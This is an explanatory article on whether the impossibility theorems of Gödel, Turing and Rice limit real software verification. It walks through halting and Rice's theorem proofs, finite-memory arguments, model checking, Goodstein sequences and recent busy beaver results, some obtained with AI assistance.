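# Do Gödel's and Turing's impossibility theorems limit real software verification?

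## What do the theorems of Gödel, Turing and Rice say?

Software verification is the attempt to prove that a program does what it should, rather than only testing it on examples. A specification states precisely what the program should do. A verifier is a tool that tries to prove or refute that a program meets its specification, and it may answer "unknown". Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that no formal system settles every question about whole numbers. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method answers certain yes-or-no questions about programs, and Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that the same holds for nearly every question about what programs compute. Engineers do verify software, although people often cite these theorems as reasons why nobody can. The exact statements of the theorems show that the two don't conflict. The proofs are also worth knowing because they are short and show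 the kind of program that causes the difficulty.

The theorems grew out of David Hilbert's plan to formalise all of mathematics, prove the result complete and free of contradiction, and find a procedure for deciding whether any given statement is a theorem. In 1930 Hilbert told an audience in Königsberg that there is no unsolvable problem. Pressler notes in *Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard* that Gödel had announced his first result the day before.

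### Formal systems

A formal system is a fixed set of axioms and rules. An algorithm must be able to recognise the axioms and correct uses of the rules, so that it can check whether any finite sequence of formulas is a proof. A computer can therefore list all the system's proofs by going through every string of symbols in order of length and keeping those that pass the check. The list never ends, but every proof eventually appears on it. Peano arithmetic, which has axioms for adding and multiplying whole numbers and for induction, is a formal system. So is the set theory ZFC, which is more than sufficient for all ordinary mathematics, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*.

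A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. An inconsistent system proves everything, so only consistent ones are of interest. A system is sound if everything it proves is true. Soundness implies consistency, but a system can be consistent and still prove falsehoods, much as a person can hold a false belief that clashes with none of their other beliefs. A statement is independent of a system if the system can neither prove nor refute it, and a system with no independent statements is complete. (Logicians also call independent statements "undecidable". That word has a different meaning for problems, which comes next, and the double use has caused a good deal of confusion.)

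### The halting problem

The halting problem is the task of deciding, for any program and input, whether the program eventually stops or runs forever. Running the program settles the question only if it stops, because a program that is still running after a year could stop later. The problem is undecidable, which means that no single algorithm answers it correctly for every program and input.

Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, give the usual proof in a few lines. Programs are text, so a program can take another program as its input, or even itself. Suppose that someone has written a procedure `halts(p, x)` which always returns the right answer about program `p` on input `x`. Then anyone can use it as a part of this program:

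```
contrary(p):
    if halts(p, p):  loop forever
    else:            stop
```

Given a program `p`, `contrary` finds out whether `p` would stop on its own text, and then does the opposite. Now run `contrary` on its own text. If `halts(contrary, contrary)` returns "yes", `contrary` goes into its endless loop, so the answer was wrong. If it returns "no", `contrary` stops at once, and the answer was wrong again. The procedure `halts` therefore cannot exist. The argument uses nothing about `halts` except that it is a program and always returns a correct answer, so neither a faster processor nor a cleverer algorithm offers a way round. (It does assume unlimited memory, which no real computer has.)

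Textbooks give Turing a little too much credit for the halting theorem. Hamkins and Nenu point out that his 1936 paper never uses the word "halt" and that its machines are designed to run forever. Turing proved that no procedure decides whether a machine prints digits forever, and then that none decides whether a machine ever prints a given symbol. The second problem is equivalent to the halting problem. The self-referring argument about halting appears in a 1952 book by Stephen Kleene, and the name "halting problem" in a 1958 book by Martin Davis.

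### From halting to incompleteness

Gödel's own proof constructs a sentence of arithmetic that amounts to "this sentence is not provable". A shorter proof uses the halting problem, and Aaronson, in *Rosser's Theorem via Turing machines*, prefers it for teaching computer scientists. It relies on the fact that arithmetic can express statements about programs. A run of a program is a sequence of memory states. A number can encode that sequence, and addition, multiplication and comparison are enough to express whether each state follows correctly from the one before. The course handout *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem via Undecidability of the Halting Problem* states this precisely: for every machine and input, there is an arithmetical formula that some whole number satisfies exactly when the machine accepts the input.

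Suppose a sound formal system F contains, for each program M, either a proof that M stops or a proof that M never stops. We could then decide whether any given M stops by listing the proofs of F one after another until we reach one of these two. We would always reach one, and its conclusion would be true because F is sound. This procedure would decide the halting problem, which no procedure can do. So for every sound formal system that can express such statements, there is at least one program that the system can prove neither to stop nor to run forever.

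If M does stop, a system with a little arithmetic can prove it by writing out the finite run step by step. The halting questions that F leaves open therefore all concern programs that never stop, and the statement that F fails to prove, "M never stops", is true. Fortnow, in *Turing Machines and Godel's Theorems* (2003), reaches the same conclusion by comparing two collections of programs. No procedure can list all the programs that never accept their own text, but a procedure can list all the programs for which ZFC proves this, by going through the proofs. The two collections must therefore differ, so some program never accepts its own text although ZFC has no proof that it doesn't.

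Mathematicians usually state Gödel's first theorem with a weaker assumption, that the formal system is consistent. Every consistent system that contains a modest amount of arithmetic has independent statements. Gödel's own proof assumed slightly more than consistency, and J. Barkley Rosser showed in 1936 that consistency is enough. Aaronson derives Rosser's version, too, from a fact about programs. The task is to report correctly whether a program accepts or rejects if it stops, and to give any answer at all if it doesn't. No algorithm can do even this more lenient task for every program.

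Gödel's theorem would be false without its condition about arithmetic. The theory of whole numbers with addition but no multiplication is complete, and an algorithm can decide every statement in it. The same is true of the theory of the real numbers with addition and multiplication, as Alfred Tarski showed, and of Euclidean geometry.

Gödel's second theorem is that a consistent system F cannot prove its own consistency, provided F contains a little more arithmetic than the first theorem requires. A short web page, *godel second incompleteness theorem by turing machines*, also derives this from a program. The program M takes a program `p`, searches for a proof in F that `p` never stops when run on its own text, and stops if it finds one. If M stops when run on its own text, it has found a proof in F that it does not stop. But the record of the run gives a proof in F that it does stop, so F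 is inconsistent. Hence, if F is consistent, M never stops on its own text. This reasoning is simple enough to carry out inside F. So if F could prove its own consistency, it could also prove that M never stops on its own text. M would then find that proof and stop, which would make F inconsistent.

This is less damaging than it sounds. Paulson (2021), in *Do Gödel's incompleteness theorems matter?*, observes that nobody would use F without already believing it consistent. He adds that one can add an axiom that implies F's consistency and continue working, with a proof assistant (a program for writing and checking formal proofs) if one likes. In 1986, Natarajan Shankar used a computer to check a proof of Gödel's first theorem.

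### A short program that carries an open problem

The program `contrary` is an odd thing that nobody would write for any other purpose. But quite natural programs can also be hard to settle. Goldbach's conjecture, from 1742, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Consider this program, which takes no input:

```
n = 4
while n is the sum of two primes:
    n = n + 2
stop
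```

The test for each `n` takes a finite time because there are only finitely many pairs of smaller primes to try. The program stops if it finds an even number that is not the sum of two primes, and otherwise it runs forever. Deciding whether it stops would therefore settle Goldbach's conjecture.

This takes only a small program. A Turing machine is a table of instructions for reading and writing symbols on a tape, and its number of states is roughly the number of rows in the table. *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (Yedidia and Aaronson, 2016) describes a Goldbach machine with 4,888 states, built with tools meant for more complicated statements. Two readers of the preprint soon produced machines with 47 and 31 states. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) cites one with 25 states, whose construction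 others have verified with the proof assistant Lean.

Goldbach's conjecture is still open. In September 2026 the AI system GPT-6 Astra proved a weaker result, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (2026). The result is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two numbers that each have an odd number of prime factors, counted with repetition. Goldbach's conjecture would imply this because a prime has one prime factor, but the result does not imply the conjecture.

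A statement can stay unproved for centuries without being independent. Paulson mentions occasional speculation that Goldbach's conjecture and the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of the primes, are real-life cases of Gödel's incompleteness. Blanchard and colleagues cite a 744-state machine that halts only if the Riemann hypothesis is false, and when they wrote, nobody knew whether it would stop. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the hypothesis, obtained with Anthropic's AI system Claude and written in about 17 million lines of Lean, as Yates (2026) describes in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. The machine therefore runs forever, which was very hard to establish but possible to prove.

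### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem shows that every non-trivial semantic property of programs is undecidable, not only whether they stop. A semantic property concerns what a program computes, such as whether it returns the square of its input, rather than how its text is written, such as whether it contains fewer than a hundred lines. It is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. Undecidable means that no algorithm determines, for every program, whether the program has the property.

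Take the property "adds two numbers", about as modest a specification as one could write. Let T be any program that takes no input, and build from it a second program:

```
add_T(a, b):
    run T for a + b steps
    if T has stopped:  return a + b + 1
    else:              return a + b
```

If T never stops, `add_T` returns the correct sum for every pair of whole numbers. If T stops after, say, 1,000 steps, `add_T` is right for sums below 1,000 and wrong for sums of 1,000 or more. So `add_T` adds two numbers correctly in every case if and only if T never stops. An algorithm that could determine, for every program, whether it adds two numbers could be applied to `add_T` to decide whether T stops. No such algorithm exists, because the halting problem is undecidable.

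`add_T` always stops, so the difficulty would remain even in a language in which every program must stop, as long as programs could still count the steps of other programs. If T is the Goldbach program, `add_T` is a correct adder if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true. Nobody has found a counterexample, so nobody knows of a sum that this adder gets wrong.

The general proof is similar. If programs that never stop on any input lack the property, we pick a program G that has it and build a new program that first runs T and then does whatever G does. If T stops, the new program computes the same thing as G, so it has the property. If T does not stop, the new program never stops on any input, so it lacks the property. If programs that never stop have the property, we instead pick a G that lacks it, and the same construction gives a program that has the property exactly when T does not stop.

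### "Every" and "some"

It is easy to slide from these theorems to a much stronger claim. To see where the slide happens, let V be any sound verifier for halting that always finishes, with the answer "halts", "never halts" or "unknown". Write the contrary program again, with V in it:

```
contrary_V(p):
    if V(p, p) returns "halts":  loop forever
    else:                        stop
```

Suppose the program is run on its own text. If V returned "halts", the program would loop, and if V returned "never halts", the program would stop, so either answer would be wrong. V is sound, so it returns "unknown", and the program then stops. This argument therefore proves that the program halts, which V failed to prove.

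A different verifier can succeed. Adding one line to V that returns "halts" for this program on this input produces a new verifier that is still sound and handles the case on which V failed. The new verifier fails on its own contrary program, but another line would fix that failure, and so on without end. For each program in the series, some sound verifier gives the correct answer.

So every sound verifier fails on some program, but there is no single program on which they all fail. To see why, take any program and input, and consider two trivial verifiers. One answers "halts" for that program and input, the other answers "never halts", and both answer "unknown" for everything else. One of the two is sound and gives the right answer. Nobody knows which one that is for the Goldbach program, but any single question is decidable in Turing's sense, even if its answer is unknown.

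Neither of those verifiers gives reasons, so one might require a proof in a formal system instead. The limit then has the same form: for every such system there is a program whose behaviour it cannot settle, and the program depends on the system. Pressler describes a program that searches the theorems of ZFC for a contradiction and stops if it finds one. If ZFC is consistent, the program never stops, but by Gödel's second theorem ZFC cannot prove this. ZFC together with an axiom that implies its consistency can prove it, so Pressler goes too far in concluding that "mathematics is not powerful enough to ever prove the behavior of this program". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the belief that Gödel found absolutely unprovable truths as a common misunderstanding, since any statement is provable in some system, if only in one that has it as an axiom. Pressler's claim has some support,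 because the encyclopedia also grants that mathematicians today would not find a proof that needs more than ZFC unproblematic and conclusive, but a dispute over an axiom does not make the proof impossible.

The theorems also leave open whether any given program is hard to verify. They guarantee only that failures exist somewhere among all possible programs. The example constructed in the proof, `contrary_V`, contains a full copy of the verifier it defeats, but other failures may be much simpler, as the Goldbach program suggests. We cannot always prove that a program halts, but this does not mean that we never can, although people often treat the two claims as the same in conversation.

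Blanchard and colleagues illustrate the difference on a large scale. They needed to know whether each of 181,385,789 five-state Turing machines stops when started on a blank tape. No method can decide this for every Turing machine, so they wrote a collection of partial methods, each of which works for some family of machines. These settled all but 13 machines, and they found individual proofs for the rest. The proof assistant Coq has checked the whole result.

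### What a verifier has to give up

A verifier is sound if it never reports a proof of a false property. It is complete if it proves the property for every program that has it. For a non-trivial semantic property, no verifier can be sound, complete and certain to finish on every program. If one were, any result other than "proved" would mean that the program lacks the property, so the verifier would decide the property, which Rice showed is impossible.

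Giving up completeness always allows a verifier to be sound and to finish on every program. In the extreme case, it returns "unknown" every time, and the practical work is making that answer rare. Giving up soundness instead allows a verifier to be complete and always finish. Testing is an example, at least for programs that always stop. A fixed set of tests finishes and passes every correct program, but it also passes some faulty ones. It would pass `add_T` if T stopped only after a million steps and all the tests used small numbers.

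A sound verifier for the property "adds two numbers" is incomplete even if it is allowed to run forever on some programs. Halting on a given input is different, because one can run the program and report "halts" if it stops. That method is sound and complete, though it runs forever when the program does. Suppose a similar method existed for addition, a sound procedure that eventually proved every correct adder correct but might run forever on other programs. We could then decide whether any program T halts by running the procedure on `add_T` and running T alongside it. If T halts, we eventually see it stop. If T never halts, `add_T` is a correct adder, and the procedure eventually proves that. One of these must happen, so we could decide the halting problem, which is impossible.

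For this reason, designers who want proofs usually keep soundness, set a time limit and accept some "unknown" answers. Termination provers, which try to show that a program stops on every input, are designed this way.

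## Do the theorems apply to a computer with finite memory?

Turing's proof concerns machines with unlimited memory, which no physical computer has. The computer scientist Victor Yodaiken has argued for decades that the halting theorem therefore has no bearing on physical computers. A laptop has a fixed number of memory cells, so it can be in only finitely many states, and whether a program on it stops is decidable. Yodaiken (1991), in *Re: Halting Problem Solved! Film at 11!*, wrote that knowing whether a Turing machine can solve a problem "tells us little" about the powers of real machines.

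The argument is correct about decidability. A machine's state is the contents of all its memory, including the processor's registers and the current place in the program. If the machine receives no outside input, each state determines the next. A machine with n bits of memory has 2^n possible states, so if it is still running after 2^n steps, it has repeated a state and will loop forever. We can therefore decide whether a program halts by running it for up to 2^n steps and reporting "never halts" if it hasn't stopped by then. Counting the steps takes about n more bits, so a machine with roughly twice the memory can do this.

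The contrary program from Turing's proof doesn't rule out a halting checker for machines with limited memory. The program has to contain the checker, so it needs more memory than the machines the checker handles. For the same reason, Yodaiken notes, no single finite machine can decide halting for all finite machines, although a Turing machine can.

Checking every state is impractical for all but very small memories. At a billion steps a second, going through all the states of 32 bits takes about four seconds, and 64 bits take almost 600 years. One kilobyte is 8,192 bits and has 2^8192 states, or about 10^2466. A computer that had made 10^18 steps every second since the Big Bang would have made fewer than 10^36 by now. Marvin Minsky warned in 1967 that, for this reason, arguments based on mere finiteness may not be very significant.

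Some objections to Yodaiken are weaker than this one. People often reply that one can always plug in another disk, but a computation that never runs out of space would need an endless supply of disks and somebody to swap them forever. An opponent in the 1991 discussion pointed out that a workstation's next state depends on which key the user strikes and on every other machine in the network. Yodaiken answered that a finite-state model describes what happens when someone hits a key, and need not predict which key it will be. (A verifier can deal with this by considering every possible key at every step.)

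Computer Things' *Turing kicked us out of Heaven* (2023) raises the more interesting objection that a limit changes the question. If the Goldbach program from the previous section gives up at 999,999,999,999,999, it certainly stops, but it no longer tests Goldbach's conjecture. This explains why mathematicians care about unlimited machines, but an engineer wants to know about the program that will actually run, which has the limit. The newsletter also dismisses comparing two functions on a bounded set of inputs as mere testing, but if the functions accept no other inputs, comparing them on all of these is a proof.

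### Halting with a time limit

Pressler grants that every real program is a finite-state machine, but argues that this changes little because the halting proof has a version with a time limit. Bounded halting is the task of deciding whether a program stops on a given input within n steps. It is decidable, since we can run the program for n steps and see whether it stops. Pressler asks whether any method could always be faster than running the program.

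Suppose that `halts_within` always answers correctly and takes at most n − 2 steps. Then we can write:

```
contrary(p):
    if halts_within(p, p, n):  wait n steps, then stop
    else:                      stop
```

When `contrary` runs on its own text, either answer from `halts_within` is wrong. If `halts_within` returns "yes", `contrary` waits and takes more than n steps. If it returns "no", `contrary` stops one step later, within the limit. So no such procedure exists. This sketch ignores some overhead, as Pressler says. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved a careful version in 1965, now called the time hierarchy theorem, which shows that Turing machines can solve more problems given sufficiently more time.

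Simulation can take a number of steps exponential in the length of the question, because a large limit is short to write down. A limit of 10^30 steps, for example, takes only 31 digits to write. The time hierarchy theorem implies that no algorithm for bounded halting runs in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps below some fixed power of the question's length. The proof does not depend on any conjecture.

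The theorem rules out a shortcut that works for all programs, but we can still predict what some programs will do without running them. For example, a loop that only counts to a trillion will obviously stop, and we can see that without waiting. So Pressler's summary, that you can't know what a program will do faster than by running it, is false as a statement about every program. Going from "no shortcut works for every program" to "no program has a shortcut" is as easy a mistake to make here as it was with unlimited time.

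Nobody has proved Pressler's claim that verifying a finite machine takes, in the worst case, at least as many steps as the machine has states, which would be 2^n steps for n bits of memory. The contrary program can defeat a fast checker for n-bit machines only if it fits into n bits with the checker inside it, so the argument doesn't rule out a fast checker that uses more memory than that. The verification problem is PSPACE-complete, which means that it is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve in a polynomial amount of memory. Most researchers suspect that such problems need more than polynomial time, but nobody has proved it.

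Even very simple languages can express problems this hard. Pressler describes one with only true/false variables and function calls, and no loops or recursion. The first function calls the second with both values of a variable and requires both calls to succeed. The second function tries both values of another variable but requires only one success, and later functions continue to alternate between these two rules. Six functions give 64 combinations to consider, and sixty give about 10^18, although the program is only about sixty lines long.

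Knowing in advance that a program stops doesn't make verification easy either, as the `add_T` example showed. Pressler adds that a counter could end every loop after 2^100 iterations without any user noticing. This trivial edit would guarantee that any program stops, but it wouldn't make the program easy to verify.

Turing would probably not have minded the shift from whether a problem can be solved to how much computation it takes. In a 1952 BBC discussion, which Pressler quotes, the mathematician Max Newman objected that a machine must find its answer within a reasonable time. Turing replied that this time factor would involve "all the real technical difficulty".

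### Checking every state

Model checking, a branch of verification, relies on finiteness. A model checker determines whether a finite model of a design meets a specification. If it doesn't, the tool produces a counterexample, a run that leads to the fault. In *Model Checking*, Edmund Clarke, Allen Emerson and Joseph Sifakis trace the method to papers from 1981, which Clarke and Emerson wrote in the United States and Sifakis wrote independently in France.

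In its simplest form, the checker starts with the initial state and adds every state that the model can reach from it in one step, whatever the input. It then does the same for the new states, and continues until no new ones appear. This must happen eventually, since there are finitely many. If none of the states on the list violates the specification, no run of the model ever will. (Properties such as "every request eventually gets an answer" need more work, because they concern whole runs.)

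The difficulty is the length of the list of possible states. *Practical Verification of Embedded Software* (Staunstrup et al., 2000) gives the example of a video recorder with a motor that is stopped or moving forwards or backwards, a playing head that is up or down, and a power switch that is on or off. These have 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations. Each additional two-state component doubles the number, so a hundred of them multiply it by about 10^30. This growth is called the state-explosion problem. Sifakis told Communications of the ACM that it is one of the two basic limits of model checking, the other being the difficulty of building a faithful model.

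Model checkers can describe many states with one formula instead of listing them one by one. The formula "the motor is moving and the head is up" describes four of the recorder's twelve states, and in a larger design a formula of the same length can describe billions. Given a formula for one set of states, the checker can compute a formula for all the states reachable in the next step. The method works well when the formulas stay short, but no theorem guarantees that they will.

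Staunstrup and colleagues used it on a train controller built from 1,421 small state machines. The design nominally has 10^476 states, about as many as 200 bytes of memory allow. That was too many to list, and working forwards from the initial state failed even with formulas, but working backwards succeeded. To check whether the controller can reach some combination of states, their tool starts with that combination and finds the states that could lead to it, looking only at the machines involved. It adds another machine only if one already under consideration depends on it. The largest group that had to be treated together contained 234 machines, and the tool seldom needed even a third of a group. It ran 6,046 such checks in a few minutes on an ordinary PC with 32 megabytes of memory.

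The questions were modest, such as whether the controller could get stuck or whether part of the design could never be used, and the model left out most arithmetic. But each answer covered every possible run, which testing could not have done. In a smaller example from the same paper, a control panel for two aircraft motors must never let both overheat at once. Staunstrup and colleagues ran a simulation that pressed buttons at random for several weeks and found no fault, but the exhaustive method took only seconds to find a 38-step sequence that would let both motors overheat.

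Pressler cites a 2005 result that dividing a system into modules does not, in general, make it tractable to verify. The train controller doesn't contradict this, because its designers had built it from mostly independent parts and the tool could exploit that independence.

Engineers have achieved similar results on products. Rockwell Collins' *Lessons from Twenty Years of Industrial Formal Methods* (2012) describes software that controls which information appears on which cockpit display and has over 10^37 reachable states. The company's engineers checked 573 properties and corrected 98 errors in early designs. They reported no errors discovered in the field.

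### A proof that claims to go further

In *Why there is no general solution to the problem of software verification*, Symons and Horner (2019) offer a proof that they say would hold even if the halting problem were solvable. If the proof applied to real computers, software verification would have no general solution even for machines with finite memory.

In the proof, a "model" of a set of axioms is a structure in which those axioms are true. Symons and Horner require a verification to show that every model of the specification corresponds to some model of the program. They suppose that the specification includes Robinson arithmetic, which is Peano arithmetic without induction, on a universal Turing machine. The Löwenheim–Skolem theorem implies that these axioms have infinitely many essentially different models. Checking each model takes some minimum time, so the verification would never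 finish.

The theorems apply to a computer's arithmetic only if its memory is unbounded. One axiom of Robinson arithmetic is that adding 1 to a number never gives 0, and another is that adding 1 to different numbers gives different results. Together they require infinitely many numbers. In the 64-bit arithmetic of an ordinary processor, adding 1 to the largest unsigned number does give 0. A finite list of axioms can describe this arithmetic so exactly that all its models are copies of one another, so only one needs to be checked. Symons and Horner concede that one could test arithmetic on a small finite domain, but think it highly unlikely that scientific users would accept such a restriction. However, scientific software already runs on computers whose arithmetic has a finite domain, though not a small one.

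The proof has a problem even with unlimited memory, because a verifier need not check the models one by one. A short proof from the axioms that 1 is not 0 covers all of them. A referee objected that the extra models are not what anyone means by arithmetic. Symons and Horner replied with a second construction. They take a sentence that the axioms leave open, add either it or its negation to the axioms, and repeat the process to get infinitely many models, all of which they call standard. But the ordinary whole numbers are a single structure, in which the sentence is either true or false, so adding whichever of the two is false there gives axioms with only non-standard models.

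Another argument in the same paper applies even when memory is finite. A program of 1,000 lines with a two-way branch every ten lines has 2^100 paths, and testing one path per second would take about three trillion times the age of the universe. This makes testing every path impractical, but the number of paths is a poor measure of how hard the program is to verify. Suppose that each of the hundred branches either adds 1 to a counter or leaves it alone. The counter's value is always between 0 and 100, so a tool that tracks the possible values after each branch has about 5,000 cases to consider. Symons and Horner conclude that the methods they survey are tractable only for programs with fewer than about ten branches, although they also report that model checkers have verified circuits with 10^50 states.

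Yodaiken is right that undecidability disappears once memory is finite, but as Pressler points out, this alone doesn't make any program easier to verify. A bug in a 1,000-line program can always be found in principle, but finding it could take anywhere from a few seconds to longer than the universe will last, depending on the program.

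## Has incompleteness ever stood in the way of verifying a program?

Nobody seems to have reported a verification project that failed because of Gödel's theorem. Such a failure would require a program that meets its specification but that the verifier's formal system cannot prove correct. This cannot happen in principle when memory is finite, because even a weak system can check a complete list of the machine's states. Such lists are usually far too long to check in practice, so verifiers tend to reason about an idealised program whose numbers can grow without limit. Incompleteness does apply to idealised programs, and logicians have constructed examples of correct ones that a given system cannot prove correct.

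### A short program that Peano arithmetic cannot verify

Reuben Goodstein described one of them in 1944 as a number sequence. The first step is to write the starting number as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents written the same way, then replace every 2 with a 3 and subtract 1. The next step is to write the result in powers of 3 the same way, replace every 3 with a 4 and subtract 1 again. The process continues with 4, 5 and so on until the value is 0.

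From 3 the sequence is short. Since 3 is 2 + 1, the next value is 3 + 1 − 1 = 3. In base 3 this is a single 3, which becomes 4 − 1 = 3. Now the value is smaller than the base, so there is nothing left to replace, and the remaining values are 2, 1 and 0. From 4 the sequence starts like this:

| Base | Value | Written in this base | With ω in place of the base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2^2 | ω^ω |
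| 3 | 26 | 2·3^2 + 2·3 + 2 | ω^2·2 + ω·2 + 2 |
| 4 | 41 | 2·4^2 + 2·4 + 1 | ω^2·2 + ω·2 + 1 |
| 5 | 60 | 2·5^2 + 2·5 | ω^2·2 + ω·2 |
| 6 | 83 | 2·6^2 + 6 + 5 | ω^2·2 + ω + 5 |

The values keep growing for a very long time, but the sequence eventually reaches 0. The number of steps this takes has more than 121 million digits.

The last column shows why it must. The symbol ω stands for something larger than every whole number, and logicians call the expressions in this column ordinals. To compare two ordinals, we look at the highest power of ω first and then at the next, much as we compare dates by year before month. Changing the base doesn't change the ordinal, because ω has already replaced the base. Subtracting 1 makes it smaller. In the step from base 5 to base 6, for example, there are no units to subtract from, so the subtraction breaks up one of the two sixes and leaves 5 units. The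 ordinal is smaller even though the units have risen from 0 to 5, because the coefficient of ω has dropped from 2 to 1.

Ordinals cannot decrease forever. In ω^2·2 + ω·2 + 1, the units can decrease only finitely often before the coefficient of ω has to, and that coefficient can decrease only finitely often before the coefficient of ω^2 has to. Each time a coefficient decreases, the lower ones may become enormous, but they are always finite. The same argument, nested more deeply, covers expressions with ω in the exponents. The program that computes the sequence therefore stops from every starting number. The ordinal is a ranking function for the program's loop, a quantity that decreases at every step and cannot do so forever.

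Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris proved in 1982 that Peano arithmetic cannot prove this. It can prove that the program stops from 4, or from any other particular number, because it can carry out the nested argument to any fixed depth. A proof of the general statement has to cover every depth. Gerhard Gentzen had shown in 1936 that induction over all these ordinals is enough to prove Peano arithmetic consistent, so by Gödel's second theorem Peano arithmetic cannot prove that this induction is valid. A sound verifier limited to Peano arithmetic could therefore never prove that this program, which is about five lines long, always stops.

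This program's running time is absurd, but fast programs can have the same problem. One such program reads a number n, checks whether n encodes a proof of 0 = 1 in Peano arithmetic, loops forever if it does, and stops if it doesn't. Each check is quick. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, the program stops on every input, but Peano arithmetic cannot prove that the program stops on every input.

### Using a stronger system

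Verifiers can use systems stronger than Peano arithmetic. ZFC easily proves that no sequence of ordinals decreases forever, and so do the systems behind the proof assistants Coq and Lean. ACL2, a prover that chip makers use, has this principle built in and accepts a recursive function if an ordinal of the kind in Goodstein's argument decreases at each recursive call.

Paulson treats such moves as routine, so he doesn't see incompleteness as an obstacle to formalisation. Like the logician Torkel Franzén, he thinks its main consequence for mathematics is inexhaustibility, meaning that nobody can write down a system of axioms from which all mathematical truths follow. He thinks this is a good thing, and is scornful of most of the other consequences people have drawn.

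Paulson grants that some well-known questions are independent of ZFC, notably the continuum hypothesis, which concerns the number of real numbers. But these questions have no bearing on whether a program halts. Similarly, BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* cites a theorem of Joseph Shoenfield which implies that if ZFC can prove that a program runs forever, so can ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice. Adding the continuum hypothesis or its negation would not make this provable for any more programs.

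Anyone who uses Lean is already working in a system stronger than ZF. *CIC + EM ⊢ Con(ZF)* (Carneiro, 2026) proves the consistency of ZF inside Lean's type theory, adding only the axiom that every statement is either true or false. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) shows that Lean proves exactly the same statements about whether programs halt as ZFC with an added axiom that there are infinitely many "strongly inaccessible cardinals". The same holds for a larger class of statements that includes these. Strongly inaccessible cardinals are infinite sizes so large that ZFC, if it is consistent, cannot prove that even one exists.

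Users of a stronger system have to assume more. If an added axiom were inconsistent with the others, the verifier could prove anything, including that a faulty program is correct. Paulson therefore recommends adding axioms only "if not too strong".

### How small can an independent program be?

ZF has its own independent programs. The standard example is the search for a contradiction described earlier, and since 2016 people have competed to write it as a Turing machine with as few states as possible. Yedidia and Aaronson's first machine had 7,910 states, and relied on a result by Harvey Friedman whose proof has not appeared. BusyBeaverWiki gives the later history, from which these are the main steps:

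| States | Date | Discoverer |
|---|---|---|
| 7,910 | May 2016 | Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson |
| 1,919 | May 2016 | Stefan O'Rear |
| 748 | May 2016 | Stefan O'Rear |
| 643 | July 2024 | Rohan Ridenour |
| 432 | August 2025 | Andrew Wade |
| 254 | 13 October 2026 | Mira, using ChatGPT |
| 215 | 21 October 2026 | Vladimir Reshetnikov |

Much of the progress up to 2025 came from better compilers. AI models then helped find some of the later machines, and Claude helped write proofs in Coq (now called Rocq) for the last three, including one with 230 states that the table omits. The record was still 215 in early November 2026. Aaronson has conjectured that 20 states are enough for ZF and 10 for Peano arithmetic.

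A machine whose halting depends on the consistency of a weaker system can be smaller. theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes a report of a 192-state machine, found on 16 November with GPT-6 Astra, that halts only if a set theory called New Foundations is inconsistent. New Foundations is stronger than Peano arithmetic and weaker than ZF. If it is consistent, the machine never halts, a fact that ZF can prove but Peano arithmetic cannot. Similarly, Lean can prove that the 215-state machine never halts, because Carneiro has used Lean to prove that ZF is consistent. The wiki also lists a 493-state machine for a set theory stronger than Lean, and Lean cannot settle whether that machine halts unless the set theory is inconsistent.

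A 215-state machine is tiny by software standards, so a program's small size doesn't protect it from incompleteness. But each of these machines only searches for a contradiction in some theory. An engineer verifying the 215-state machine would already know that it never halts, at least if they trust ZF enough to use it.

### Open problems and independent ones

These machines were designed to be independent. One can also check all programs of a given size, whatever their purpose, to see whether proof fails for any of them. The "busy beaver" game, which Tibor Radó invented in 1962, leads to this exercise. Its aim is to find, among the Turing machines with n states, the one that runs longest before halting (Quanta Magazine, 2025). Knowing that record time, S(n), would settle the halting problem for all n-state machines started on a blank tape, because any of them that runs for more than S(n)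 steps will never stop.

The first four values are 1, 6, 21 and 107. In 1990 Allen Brady predicted that nobody would ever prove the fifth to be 47,176,870. Blanchard and colleagues proved it in Coq by determining whether each of the 181 million machines mentioned earlier halts. For most of the machines that run forever, they found a set of configurations that includes the starting one and no halting ones, and that no step can leave. One of the others runs chaotically for more than 5 × 10^51 steps before it settles into a loop. BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026), a monthly digest, reports that Marcelo Fornet and others translated the whole proof into Lean in July 2026, with Claude doing much of the translation.

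Coq is stronger than ZF, so a proof in Coq does not guarantee that one exists in ZF. But according to BusyBeaverWiki, this proof uses only what ZF can express. So for every Turing machine with five states or fewer, ZF can prove whether it halts when started on a blank tape.

Nobody has proved whether a six-state machine called Antihydra halts. The answer depends on a sequence that starts at 8. If a number x is even, the next is 3x/2, and if it is odd, the next is (3x − 1)/2, which gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135 and so on. The machine halts if at any point the sequence has produced more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. If odd and even numbers turn up about equally often, as they seem to, this will never happen, and Blanchard and colleagues put the chance that it does at about 5 × 10^−224,394,395. But proving that the machine never halts seems hard, since the rule resembles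 that of the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem. The conjecture is that repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing an odd number x by 3x + 1 eventually leads to 1 from every starting number.

Antihydra is an open problem, and nobody has shown that it is independent of any formal system. John Conway proved in 1972 that no algorithm decides all problems of the Collatz type. Every sound formal system therefore leaves some of them undecided, but this doesn't show whether a particular one is independent. Open problems also get solved, as the Riemann hypothesis was (Aaronson, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Two months before the proof, Joseph Shunia had published a machine for the hypothesis with only 120 states, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026).

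The list of unsettled six-state machines is shrinking too, in large part because of AI solvers. Counting equivalent machines once, it fell from 964 entries on 8 September 2026 to 608 on 30 October, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*. Blanchard and colleagues nevertheless predict, deliberately echoing Brady, that nobody will ever prove the value of S(6).

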